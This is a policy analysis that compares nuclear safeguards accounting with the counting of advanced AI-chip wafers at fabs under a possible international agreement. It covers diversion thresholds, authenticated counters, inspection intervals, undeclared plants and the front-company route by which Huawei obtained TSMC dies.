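Mask records help inspectors tell products apart. A scanner reads a code on each mask before using it, so inspectors can use its log to count the wafers that received a particular layer of an AI processor. The count for the first layer, minus rework, could serve as an independent count of wafer starts. Wafers exposed with a second mask carrying the same code would still be counted if the scanner reported every use, but not if the operator used that mask on a scanner outside the monitoring system.

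Tracking photoresist has the same problems as bulk accounting. If each coating takes 2 ml, the declared wafers use 3,200 litres a month and the hidden ones another 80 litres, or 20 four-litre bottles. An operator could hide the difference by reducing each dose from 2 ml to 1.95 ml. Gas consumption is even harder to interpret, because machines use large amounts to clean their chambers. A change in the cleaning schedule could easily affect gas use more than 500 hidden wafers would.

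Purchase records are exact, but they leave the test-wafer and outside-supplier loopholes open. Electricity use is the weakest check on a small number of hidden starts, because air handling and cooling run whether or not wafers are moving. If only a fifth of the site's demand varies with output, 2.5 per cent more wafers would raise consumption by 0.5 per cent, and a warm week could raise it as much. Power data would be more useful for detecting that a supposedly closed fab had restarted.

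These records are more convincing together than separately. Ehinger and Johnson describe a small German reprocessing plant where inspectors copied readings from the paper charts of 25 selected tanks. The operator controlled the instruments, but falsifying several charts consistently would have taken a lot of manual work. In a modern fab, one program could generate matching false logs for hundreds of machines, so inspectors need some records that the operator's software cannot change.

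### Data that both sides can trust

Authentication is the IAEA's term for measures that show data came from a particular device and are genuine. Suppose inspectors fit their own wafer counter to a scanner's loading port:

1. The counter records each wafer, the time and a running message number.
2. It uses a secret key, stored inside the device, to calculate a digital signature for the message.
3. Inspectors check the signature with a matching public key.

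If somebody changes 520 wafers to 500, the signature no longer matches. If somebody deletes a message, its number is missing from the sequence.

The signature protects a reading only after the counter has made it. An operator could still bypass the counter with some wafers or trick its sensor. The device therefore needs a tamper-indicating case, and inspectors need to check that wafers can't enter the scanner any other way. They should also test the counter with a known number of wafers.

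The operator, in turn, may worry that a box that records wafer movements could also contain a microphone or a radio, or copy the recipes from the scanner. Signed messages don't have to be secret, so the device can send them in plain text. The operator can then read every figure that leaves the building but cannot change any of them. The inspectors could also bring several identical counters and let the operator choose one at random to take apart. The operator would not touch the one they install, so neither side would have to trust the other's technicians.

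Ehinger and Johnson advise against giving the operator or the state any verification data before the operator has made its declaration, because the operator could adjust the declaration to match. So the counter could encrypt its messages, and the inspectors could release the key once the fab had filed its monthly account. The operator could then check that the messages contained only wafer counts, though it would have to wait a few weeks to do so.

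Most of Rokkasho's monitoring systems originally had little or no authentication, and adding it later raised their cost significantly. Ehinger and Johnson also found sharing instruments difficult and expensive, and recommend that the inspectors, the state and the operator each have their own wherever possible. In a fab, inspectors can own the counter attached to a lithography scanner, even though they can't bring their own scanner. The counter should not be connected to the fab's control system, so that it can't disrupt production or copy recipes.

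Inspectors would have trouble relying on a fab's existing cameras, door badges and alarms, which are designed to protect the company from thieves and dishonest employees. Under an inspection agreement, the company itself may be the one cheating, and it would have the passwords, the spare parts and as much time as it needed to tamper with them. An article published by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, criticises nuclear inspectors for adopting domestic security equipment with little modification.

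## How many missing chips would matter, and how soon

A gap of 200 wafers should start an investigation, but inspectors also need to know how large a loss would defeat the agreement. The sampling formula and the safe interval between visits both depend on the size of that loss. For nuclear material, the IAEA starts from the amount needed for one bomb and the time needed to turn it into bomb parts.

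### How the IAEA sets its goals

The IAEA's glossary distinguishes a significant quantity, the agency's planning amount for one bomb, from a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. A significant quantity allows for material lost during processing and manufacture.

The glossary also lists conversion times, which estimate how long a state would need to turn each form of material into finished metal parts for a weapon:

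| Starting material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Oxides and other compounds of either | Same as for the metal | 1–3 weeks |
| Either material in spent fuel | Same as for the metal | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

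Uranium-235 is the isotope that sustains the chain reaction, and highly enriched uranium contains at least 20 per cent of it. The uranium figures count only this isotope, so at 50 per cent enrichment a significant quantity is 50 kg of uranium. Low-enriched uranium takes longest because a state must enrich it further before using it in a weapon.

These times assume that the state has already built the factories it needs, rehearsed the process with substitute materials and finished the rest of the weapon. They leave out transport and final assembly. The assumptions are deliberately pessimistic because inspectors might not know about a secret workshop.

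The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which somebody takes a significant quantity in a single action, from protracted diversion, in which somebody takes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over an accounting period. Inspectors look for abrupt diversion with interim visits between the main stocktakes, and for protracted diversion with the material balance for the whole period. A plant's inspection goal therefore has a quantity component, which covers the full period, and a timeliness component, which sets the checks in between.

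### A significant quantity of chips

Nobody has agreed on an equivalent for chips, so take 100,000 accelerators (AI processors) as a trial figure. If each has two dies the size of the Ascend 910C's, the example fab would need:

- 100,000 accelerators × 2 dies = 200,000 good dies
- 200,000 dies ÷ 32 good dies per wafer = 6,250 wafers
- 6,250 wafers ÷ 240,000 started a year = 2.6 per cent

At Rokkasho, 8 kg is 0.1 per cent of the plant's yearly design output. The fab's inspectors could therefore tolerate a relative error about 26 times as large as Rokkasho's inspectors could. By the method used earlier for Rokkasho, they could detect the loss from a yearly balance even if the balance had a standard uncertainty of 0.8 per cent, or about 1,900 wafers. A careful wafer count should easily be more precise than that.

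Counting good dies is harder than counting wafers. The fab's 240,000 wafers carry 19.2 million dies a year, and the trial quantity of 200,000 is just over 1 per cent of them. Understating the yield by one percentage point would hide 192,000 good dies a year, nearly the whole trial quantity. Inspectors could miscount wafers by more than a thousand and still meet the goal, but they would have to know the die yield to within about one percentage point.

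The trial figure of 6,250 wafers ignores packaging losses. If 80 per cent of the accelerators survive packaging, 100,000 working ones require 250,000 good dies, or about 7,800 wafers. Inspectors might still prefer the lower figure, because packaging could improve after the agreement sets the threshold.

### Why the threshold moves

A bomb needs a minimum amount of material, but a smaller group of chips can do the same computation as a larger one by running for longer. The right threshold for missing chips therefore depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent.

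One possible benchmark is the largest existing data centre. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, estimated that the largest one operating in December 2025 was equivalent to about 275,000 NVIDIA H200 processors, and larger ones have opened since. A much smaller possible benchmark is a single Huawei system, such as the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which according to Epoch AI is due in the last quarter of 2026 and connects up to 8,192 Ascend 950 chips.

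Converting the larger benchmark into Huawei chips requires an assumption about performance. McGuire cites an estimate by researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that the 910C performs 60 per cent as well as the H100, which is similar to the H200 but has slower memory. Epoch AI puts the 950's arithmetic speed at roughly half the H100's. The 950's figure comes from specifications, so its real performance may be lower. With the yields from the earlier examples (32 good 910C-size dies per wafer, or 82 of the 950's), the thresholds would be:

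| Threshold | Wafers with 910C-size dies | Share of yearly starts | Wafers with 950-size dies | Share of yearly starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 accelerators | 512 | 0.2% | 200 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 accelerators | 6,250 | 2.6% | 2,440 | 1.0% |
| Equivalent of 275,000 H200s | 28,600 | 12% | 13,400 | 6% |

If the threshold is one SuperPoD, the fab inspectors have little or no advantage over those at Rokkasho, because 200 unaccounted-for wafers would be enough to build one.

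A strict limit on training could require an even lower threshold. An agreement might, for example, ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. An Ascend 950 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at low precision. If it achieves 30 per cent of that in practice, about 3,900 of them could reach the limit in 100 days. Their dies would fit on 94 wafers, or 0.04 per cent of the fab's yearly starts. The trial figure of 100,000 accelerators would be much too high for this rule, since that many could reach the limit in four days.

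Better algorithms also change how many missing chips would matter. If a new method halves the computation needed to train a model with a given ability, half as many chips are enough to break a rule that limits abilities, but the number needed to break a rule that limits computation stays the same. If the aim is to stop a country from secretly matching the world's leading developers, the threshold should rise over time. McGuire reports that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown by an average of 4.2 times a year since 2018. At that rate, matching the leaders next year would take more than four times as many chips as it does this year.

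As chips improve, the number of missing accelerators that would matter falls faster than the number of missing wafers. Huawei's plans, as Epoch AI describes them, imply that the Ascend 970 of late 2028 will have four times the performance of the 950, so 25,000 of the new chips could replace 100,000 of the old. But Epoch AI expects the next manufacturing process to fit only 20 per cent more transistors into the same area, so most of the gain must come from larger dies or more dies in each package. If the rest of the gain came entirely from using more silicon, the 25,000 new chips would need about 83 per cent as much silicon as the 100,000 old ones. An agreement could therefore set its threshold in computing power and convert it into wafers for each product every year.

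### Larger fabs and several plants

The same 6,250 wafers become harder to notice as production grows. Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output to meet AI demand* reports a target of 100,000 advanced wafers within one to two years, and one of its sources mentions another 500,000 by 2030. If these are monthly figures, 6,250 wafers would be 0.5 per cent of China's yearly output at the first target and 0.09 per cent at the second. China may well miss both targets because export controls restrict its access to equipment. If it reached the second, national inspectors would need about the same relative accuracy as those at Rokkasho.

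A state could also spread a diversion over several plants. The IAEA's traditional inspection goal applies to each plant separately, so in principle a state could take half a significant quantity from each of two plants without exceeding the limit at either. It could also borrow material from one plant to fill a gap at another while inspectors are there. In the 1990s, after the discovery of undeclared nuclear material and activities in some countries, the agency began to give more weight to each state's nuclear activities as a whole.

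Fab inspectors would have to do the same. Suppose five plants each hide 1,250 wafers a year, and the inspectors' estimate of each plant's output has a standard uncertainty of 1,000 wafers. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, checking one plant alone would raise an alarm about one time in three.

If inspectors add the five balances together, the hidden wafers total 6,250. Independent errors partly cancel, so the combined uncertainty is only about 2,240 wafers (√5 × 1,000), and the chance of an alarm rises to 87 per cent. Five separate tests would give a similar chance of at least one alarm, but they would also produce a false alarm in about 23 per cent of years when no wafers were hidden. Adding the balances would not remove an error that all the plants share, such as the same false yield.

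Borrowing would be easiest between neighbouring fabs. To prevent it, inspectors could count at all the plants on the same day or seal each plant's finished stock until they had counted everywhere.

### From blank wafer to accelerator

For chips, the equivalent of conversion time is the time from each stage of production to a packaged accelerator. Epoch AI's model of Huawei's output assumes five months from wafer start to finished chip. The model starts from memory wafers, so this figure is only a rough check for processors, but it is consistent with the three months in the fab and one to two months in packaging given earlier.

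The intervals below use the shorter end of each range and leave inspectors some time to examine their results:

| Stage | Time to packaged accelerator | Nuclear material with a similar time | Longest interval between checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wafer | 4–5 months | Low-enriched uranium | 3 months |
| Wafer halfway through the fab | 2.5–3.5 months | Spent fuel | 2 months |
| Finished wafer or tested die | 1–2 months | Spent fuel | 3–4 weeks |
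| Packaged accelerator | Already complete | Metal | 1 week, with cameras and seals between checks |

We assume an owner could install stolen accelerators within a week or two, so a store of packaged accelerators needs almost constant monitoring. Sending inspectors to count blank wafers every week would be wasteful, since a thief would still need a fab and several months to turn them into anything useful. But the fab also holds finished wafers and tested dies, so inspectors should visit at least once a month.

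Like the IAEA's conversion times, these assume that the owner has everything else ready, including packaging machines and memory. In practice, memory might cause a long delay. Patel and colleagues estimate that 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory would be enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, or about eight stacks each. The trial quantity of 100,000 accelerators would therefore need about 800,000 stacks, which is 40 per cent of the two million they expected China's main memory maker, CXMT, to produce in 2026.

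Inspectors could visit less often if they also monitored memory stocks and packaging plants. But an owner might have a secret reserve of memory or use a different kind. Epoch AI expects half of Huawei's 2026 output to be a version of the Ascend 950 that doesn't need high-bandwidth memory. Without evidence about those supplies, it is safer to assume a hidden die could become an accelerator within a month.

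The speed of diversion also determines how much warning inspectors get. An operator who secretly starts 500 wafers a month needs more than a year to start 6,250, and the last of them take another four to five months to become accelerators. Monthly inspections would give inspectors several chances to notice the diversion.

If the owner expelled the inspectors and used the whole line, it could start 6,250 wafers in nine days. It could also finish the 60,000 wafers already in progress at the example fab, some of which would be days from completion. Those could yield about 1.9 million good dies, more than nine times the trial quantity. Inspectors could report the expulsion immediately, but other governments might have only a month or two to respond before the first accelerators were ready.

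A warehouse of finished dies poses a similar risk. The 2.9 million Ascend dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC equaled more than 14 trial quantities. Patel and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that this stock would run out within nine months. Inspectors would still have to look for any remaining dies before opening the first account, because a Chinese fab's production records would not include dies made in Taiwan.

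### What outsiders know now

Without inspections, estimates of China's advanced production at about the end of 2025 differ by a factor of more than two:

| Estimate | Wafers a month | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Nikkei Asia's sources, early 2026 | Under 20,000 | Output of relatively advanced chips in all of China |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 45,000 by the end of 2025 | SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below |
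| UBS, an investment bank | 30,000–50,000 in 2025 | "Advanced" fabs, possibly including 22 and 28 nm |

The figures differ partly because Nikkei Asia reports output, while Patel and colleagues forecast capacity. They call their forecast conservative, though it is the higher figure. A new line can have machines for 45,000 wafers a month but start far fewer while engineers adjust it. Nikkei Asia also doesn't say that its figure is monthly, though Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* treats it as monthly.

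The UBS figure is harder to interpret. Tom's Hardware reads it as including older 22 and 28 nm processes, which would mean that 7 nm production is well below 30,000. But the bank's note refers to "combined capacity expansion", so the figure might be the capacity that fabs add each year rather than their total capacity.

SMIC's own figures don't show how much of its capacity is advanced. Its total capacity across all processes grew by 111,000 wafers a month in 2025, to 1.06 million, according to TrendForce (2026). If SMIC uses the usual 200 mm equivalents, the increase alone equals about 49,000 wafers of 300 mm a month, more than Patel and colleagues' estimate of its entire advanced capacity. A person with knowledge of SMIC told Nikkei Asia that the company does not explicitly describe any of its plants as advanced.

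Capacity is also an unreliable guide to wafer starts. TrendForce's *China’s Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026) reports that SMIC used 93.7 per cent of its capacity and its smaller rival Hua Hong used 102.8 per cent, so a foundry can exceed its stated capacity. SMIC's co-chief executive has said that some machines the company bought early might not go into production in 2026 because it still lacks the equipment to go with them, so an analyst who counted imported machines would overestimate output.

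Later figures mostly concern growth. Patel and colleagues forecast 60,000 wafers a month for SMIC in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. TrendForce (2025) cites a 2025 Financial Times report that SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026. Hua Hong has reportedly become a second 7 nm producer, and heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* puts its expected output at several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. None of these reports shows how many wafers the plants have started.

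Estimates of finished AI chips are no more consistent. The US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 in 2025, and McGuire cites other forecasts of 300,000 to 400,000. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei alone had produced 800,000, some with TSMC dies. McGuire had used that same figure as an aggressive assumption. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire describes a "fierce debate" over the numbers and says there is legitimate uncertainty.

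Even a crude wafer account would reduce this uncertainty. Monthly estimates of 20,000 and 45,000 wafers correspond to 240,000 and 540,000 a year, or 390,000 plus or minus 150,000. That margin is 24 times the trial quantity of 6,250 wafers. If inspectors could measure starts to within 5 per cent, the margin would fall to 19,500 wafers, or about three trial quantities. At 1 per cent, it would be 3,900 wafers, which is less than one trial quantity.

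Inspectors would learn still more if they counted starts for each product. Patel and colleagues believe that SMIC used only a small part of its advanced capacity for Ascend dies in 2025, because phone processors were better business. The national total is therefore a poor guide to the number of AI chips, but inspectors could use the scanners' mask records to separate Ascend dies from phone processors. The remaining uncertainty would come mainly from yield, for which published estimates differ by a factor of two.

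These gains also depend on which plants inspectors can enter. The Financial Times report mentions three plants intended for Huawei's AI chips. Their combined capacity could eventually exceed the 2025 output of SMIC's comparable lines. If the agreement covered only SMIC, inspectors might count every wafer there correctly and still miss a large share of China's production.

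## Where wafers differ from fissile material

Inspectors can count wafers much as they count fuel assemblies, but nuclear safeguards also depend on the properties of the material. Plutonium is scarce, radioactive and usable in a bomb whoever owns it, and it lasts far longer than any treaty. A blank wafer is cheap and harmless, and the chips on a finished wafer soon fall behind newer models. Some of these differences make accounting harder, and others help inspectors.

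### Blank wafers are plentiful

SEMI (2026) reports that producers shipped 12,973 million square inches of silicon wafers in 2025, for $11.4 billion. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 110 square inches, so these shipments were equivalent to 118 million 300 mm wafers at an average price of about $96 each. In the third quarter of 2026, shipments reached 3,756 million square inches, 13.4 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Evertiq's *Silicon wafer shipments increase 13.4% in Q3 as AI demand broadens* (2026). At that rate, the world produces the trial significant quantity, equivalent to 6,250 wafers, about every 24 minutes. That many wafers would cost around $600,000.

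The real supply is larger because SEMI's data mostly cover producers outside China (Silverado, *China's Underestimated Semiconductor Silicon Wafer Industry*, 2026). Chinese firms' share of world wafer capacity rose from 3 per cent in 2020 to 28 per cent in 2025. One of them, Eswin, now makes more than a million 300 mm wafers a month (DIGITIMES, *China's Xi'an Eswin tops 1 million monthly 12-inch wafer sales and output*, 2026), so it could produce 6,250 in under five hours.

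Tracking blank wafers from their suppliers would therefore do little to limit secret production. A 0.1 per cent gap in Eswin's accounts would come to 12,000 wafers a year, nearly two trial quantities. Fabs that make older chips also buy 300 mm wafers, and any of them could pass some on.

Differences in wafer quality may help inspectors for a while. China wants its chipmakers to buy more than 70 per cent of their wafers from domestic suppliers in 2026, but an industry executive quoted in Nikkei Asia's *China targets 70% advanced domestic silicon wafer use by 2026* (2026) said some advanced chips still need wafers from the leading foreign firms. Inspectors could use those firms' sales records to set a rough upper limit on the output of such chips. This probably won't work for long, because Chinese suppliers are gaining ground. Silverado cites figures showing that local production met 25 per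 cent of China's demand for 300 mm wafers in 2022 and 45 per cent in 2025, and Eswin already supplies TSMC.

Blank wafers are common, but so is uranium in the ground, and the IAEA applies its full accounting only once uranium is pure enough for fuel-making or enrichment. Fab inspectors could likewise begin their main account when a blank enters production. The abundance of blanks weakens the check on purchases but doesn't affect the count on the production line.

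### Tracking the machines instead

Chip-making machines cost far more than silicon. Manufacturers billed $48.84 billion for them in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Global Semiconductor Equipment Billings Rise 45% to Record $48.84 Billion* (2026). That is more than four times what wafer makers earned in all of 2025.

Some of the machines also come from very few suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV lithography machines, and they recommend tracking manufacturing equipment as well as chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a separate category for equipment used in lithography, etching, testing, packaging and other steps.

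The proper counterpart of fissile material may therefore be machines rather than wafers. Machines are easier to track than blank silicon. A lithography scanner, for example, is large, has a serial number and needs spare parts, often from its manufacturer.

But a list of machines shows only what a fab could make. Suppose a scanner averages 150 wafers an hour, including time lost to maintenance. It can make 108,000 passes a month, enough for 1,350 wafers with 80 layers each. If the other machines could keep up, one unlisted scanner could support about 16,200 wafers a year, or 2.6 trial quantities. The list would be the same if the scanner spent the year making phone chips or standing idle.

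Machines are also less scarce for 7 nm-class chips than for the newest ones. According to Patel and colleagues, an older ASML scanner, the NXT:1980, can make 7 nm-class logic chips, and export rules allow it into China. Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, reports that Chinese suppliers' share of the machines in China's fabs rose from about 25 per cent to 35 per cent in 2025. These suppliers remain behind in lithography and advanced measurement, according to Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*. Inspectors who wanted to track machines should therefore start with scanners.

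Skill strongly affects yield and is also scarce. Inspectors cannot seal it as they can nuclear material, and it spreads as people change jobs. Patel and colleagues attribute the rapid progress of the Chinese memory maker CXMT partly to engineers it hired from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron.

A lithography scanner is more like a uranium centrifuge. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, which is a better match because both are scarce products that their owners can use. Inspectors would need to account for both machines and wafers. The list of machines would give an upper limit on what all plants could make, including any secret ones, and the wafer account would show what the declared plants did make.

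### Which chips to control

Plutonium can be used in a weapon whatever its owner intends, so the IAEA can define it by composition and weight, and a laboratory can settle most disputes. The exception also depends on composition, as the 8 kg figure doesn't apply to plutonium that is at least 80 per cent plutonium-238, an isotope that gives off a lot of heat.

A wafer's importance depends on the pattern printed on it and how people later use the chips. Two wafers can pass through the same machines on the same day, one carrying phone processors and the other AI processors. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues defines AI chips as circuits "designed primarily for AI computations" and leaves the details to an annex. An inspector can't measure what a designer primarily intended, and a company could describe an AI processor as a graphics chip.

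Relabeling a chip wouldn't change what it can do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calculates that 100 high-end gaming processors have the same computing power as 33 H100s. An agreement to control groups of only a few dozen AI chips would therefore have to deal with ordinary consumer products too.

An agreement could draw the line in several places:

| Basis of the definition | What inspectors would check | Main weakness |
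|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | Whether the wafer went through a 7 nm-class line | Includes phone chips, and "7 nm" has no exact meaning |
| Design | The masks and the layout of the die | Requires access to secret designs |
| Performance | The speed of the finished chip | Designers can stay just below the limit |
| Use | What the chip computes in a data centre | Nobody can know this when the wafer leaves the fab |

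Companies already design chips to fit such limits. Nvidia made the H20, a deliberately weakened AI processor, for the Chinese market, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. A per-chip speed limit might also lead a designer to use several smaller chips instead of one large one.

The manufacturing process is probably the best basis for accounting in a fab. Inspectors would count every wafer on an advanced line, then use the mask records to separate phone chips from AI processors. Any wafer they couldn't classify would stay in the controlled account, so AI chips would be less likely to go untracked by mistake.

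Hardware that physically can't do certain work would make the line clearer. Scher and Thiergart discuss inference-only chips, which would run finished AI models but could not practically train new ones. These would resemble low-enriched uranium, which can fuel a power station but can't be used directly in a bomb. Developing and testing them would take at least two years, and mass production longer. Scher and Thiergart also think such chips would be much more feasible against an adversary less capable than a government working in secret.

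No physical constant determines how many chips are dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals whose strict limits on training range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a factor of 1,000.

Silicon's harmlessness helps inspectors in one respect, because they can stand next to a wafer and read its number without shielding or remote-controlled equipment. The difficulty is deciding which wafers to count. Once negotiators have settled that, the count is no less accurate than it would be for fissile material.

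### No trace of a hidden die

Nuclear inspectors can sometimes detect material they haven't seen, because radioactive material leaves traces. *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security* describes how this happened in North Korea in 1992. The government declared that it had separated plutonium from spent fuel only once, in 1990, obtaining 84 grams. The plutonium it showed inspectors contained 2.4 per cent of the isotope plutonium-240, but the plutonium in the waste contained about 2.25 per cent, so they could not both have come from one operation. The IAEA concluded that North Korea had secretly separated more plutonium, in kilogram quantities, though it could not work out the full history.

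Inspectors can't tell how many wafers a fab has processed from the composition of its used chemicals, which is the same for 20,500 wafers as for 20,000. A die that isn't in use also emits nothing that a detector at the gate could pick up.

Chips are easier to find when they are running, because they use electricity and give off heat. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 MW, roughly the demand of 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. A group of 100 H100s would fit in a 12-metre container and look like any other building with air conditioning. If the owner hides the site, they think even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could escape detection. The trial quantity of 100,000 Ascend processors has the computing power of about 50,000 to 60,000 H100s, which is within that range.

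An inspector who has a die can learn much more. Analysts can remove the packaging, cut through the silicon and examine it under an electron microscope. Wire spacing, transistor shape and materials differ between manufacturers and technology generations. In 2024, TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B processors and found a die made by TSMC.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Could a National AI Forensics Lab Help Address AI Chip Smuggling?* (2022) proposes a network of laboratories for this kind of work, modeled on nuclear forensics, which scientists developed after thefts of nuclear material from the former Soviet Union in the 1990s. It suggests "fingerprinting" AI chips from random samples but does not test how well this would work.

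Physical analysis can distinguish a TSMC die from an SMIC die, but it can't distinguish an undeclared SMIC die from a declared one made on the same line. For that, inspectors would have to rely on the die's ID and the fab's records. The analysis also usually destroys the die, so they could use it only on small samples.

### Old chips matter less

Plutonium-239, the main isotope in weapons, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so plutonium that went missing in the 1970s is almost as much of a concern today as it was then.

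Chips lose their relative value much faster than fissile material does. At the growth rate McGuire reports for the largest AI training runs, a hidden stock of chips that could match this year's largest run would supply only about one seventy-fourth of the computing power needed for the largest run three years later.

Older chips fall behind newer ones, which helps inspectors if the agreement is meant to stop a country from secretly catching up with the leading developers. An error in the first year's account would then matter less each year, whereas nuclear inspectors have to keep carrying such an error forward. This doesn't help if the agreement sets a fixed limit on computation, because an old chip can still perform as many operations as it did when new.

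### Plants that nobody declared

A perfect balance at every declared plant does not show that a country has no secret ones. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, and found it where it should be. Meanwhile, Iraq was building secret enrichment plants at other sites and doing undeclared work in other buildings at Tuwaitha. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers.

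The accounts at Tuwaitha were never meant to find a plant that used different material in a different building, so missing it was not an accounting failure. Baker writes that safeguards designed around declared facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones, though each of the weapons programmes involved was discovered or abandoned before it produced a bomb. Iraq came close enough to a bomb to persuade governments to strengthen the safeguards.

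The main result was the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplementary agreement that the IAEA approved in 1997. Countries that join must declare more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines, research that doesn't involve nuclear material, and factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to collect microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium.

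According to *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security*, the IAEA can in practice conclude that all nuclear material is in peaceful use only in countries with an Additional Protocol. It must first resolve every inconsistency in its information about the country, which takes much more than balancing accounts. Baker finds no known major failure of this stronger system, which is encouraging, though undiscovered failures would not appear in the record.

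A similar protocol for chips could require declarations from equipment makers, mask shops and packaging plants, and let inspectors visit a suspect building at short notice. Wiping surfaces for traces would be less useful. It might reveal chip-making chemicals, but older fabs use many of the same ones. Inspectors would learn more from the machines if they arrived before anybody moved them.

### How well could a fab hide?

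Scher and Thiergart note that many verification plans work only if secret production of AI chips is infeasible. Koopmanschap and Barten say it is infeasible today because a fab capable of making frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build in secret, and they expect this to stay true for the next few years.

They are probably right about the newest chips, but they present no evidence from particular fabs, and part of their wider case relies on the supply chain having very few companies. China's 7 nm-class production depends less on that chain because it can do without EUV machines and China has its own memory and packaging companies.

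A secret fab could also be much smaller than a commercial one. To make 6,250 wafers a year, it would need to start only about 520 a month. Those wafers would require 41,600 passes through a scanner each month, less than half of what the single scanner in the earlier example could handle. The fab would still need at least one of every other kind of machine, a cleanroom, very pure water, a steady supply of chemicals and engineers able to run it all. Each chip would be extremely expensive, but a government that wanted hidden chips badly enough might accept the cost.

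Huawei's recent expansion shows that a big new fab would be hard to keep secret, even from outsiders with no right to inspect it. Patel and colleagues estimate that the company spent $7.3 billion on chip-making equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. They also describe large new cleanrooms and a growing group of related shell companies. But it is much harder for outsiders to tell who controls each plant and what it makes.

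Disguise is therefore more likely than complete secrecy. A government could declare that a fab makes older chips and use part of it to make 7 nm-class wafers, as Iraq did secret work at a site that inspectors already visited. Satellite images would show the building, but only someone inside could check which machines it contained and which masks they used.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that hidden fabs would become feasible if a small enough number of chips mattered. Even then, they expect a fab to be easier to find than a data centre holding those chips. They leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which is the hardest part of the problem for a Chinese fab.

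Undeclared plants are the only problem in this comparison that accounting cannot solve at all, for nuclear material or for chips. Inspectors can improve their chances of finding such plants with equipment records, visits to suspect sites and tips from intelligence agencies, but none of these gives them a quantity to enter in a material balance.

### Stocks from before the first count

An account also needs a correct opening inventory. South Africa, which had secretly built six nuclear weapons and then dismantled them, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security* calls the IAEA's work there in 1992 and 1993 arguably the most extensive reconstruction of a country's nuclear past. It went roughly as follows:

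1. South Africa declared its stock of highly enriched uranium and gave inspectors thousands of pages of operating records.
2. From these records, they calculated how much the enrichment plant should have produced.
3. They compared the result with the declared stock. A smaller stock could mean that some uranium was hidden.

The calculation depended on how much uranium-235 had ended up in the plant's waste, and South Africa's figures for this were poor. South Africa estimated that they made the expected amount of uranium-235 in the product uncertain by 526 kg, or 21 significant quantities, but said the actual gap was less than a fifth of that. In 1993, the IAEA found the declaration consistent with the records but could not strictly rule out extra production. Inspectors declared the uranium fully accounted for only after several years of waste measurements.

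South Africa's programme was small, and its government was cooperating. Larger programmes have trouble even with their own accounts. The same article reports that in 2009 the United States had 2.4 tonnes less plutonium than its records indicated, equal to 300 significant quantities. About two thirds of the difference dated from before the late 1960s, when measurements were less accurate. Britain had destroyed many of its early records, and some surviving records listed amounts without units.

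A fab's past should be easier to reconstruct than a nuclear plant's, because its software has recorded each wafer's steps and test results. Inspectors could compare those records with old purchase orders, maintenance reports and the customer's own figures. But they couldn't measure past waste, since fabs have usually thrown away rejected dies and broken wafers. If the operator had altered those records, there might be little physical evidence to contradict them.

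Chips that have left their fabs are a larger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. They think further work could trace much of the rest but might leave around a million unaccounted for. Those chips would be missing before inspectors began their accounts, and they would amount to ten times the trial quantity of 100,000.

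### TSMC's dies and the false customer

The dies that TSMC made for Huawei show that chips can be diverted even when a fab's own records are accurate. CSIS, an American think tank, refers to more than 2 million chips that Huawei allegedly obtained through front companies, while Patel and colleagues estimate 2.9 million dies.

Making 2.9 million dies of the 910C's size would have taken about 36,000 wafers, even if every die had worked. TSMC could have recorded each wafer correctly from start to shipment, except for the customer's name. If the front company had confirmed each delivery, the shipper/receiver difference and material unaccounted for (MUF) would both have been zero.

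Inspectors at the fab might still have had grounds for suspicion. They could have asked why an obscure company needed so many very large dies, and whether their layout resembled an earlier Huawei design. But the decisive check would have been where the dies were delivered. Nuclear inspectors can visit the receiving plant and check its own account, so they don't accept a receiver's name as proof of where material is. A chip account would likewise need to continue until the dies were in identified servers.

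That would have to apply to every foundry willing to make large dies for China, even if the agreement mainly concerned Chinese fabs. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei kept using shell companies to obtain other chips from TSMC, including data-centre processors and parts for the networks that connect its AI chips.

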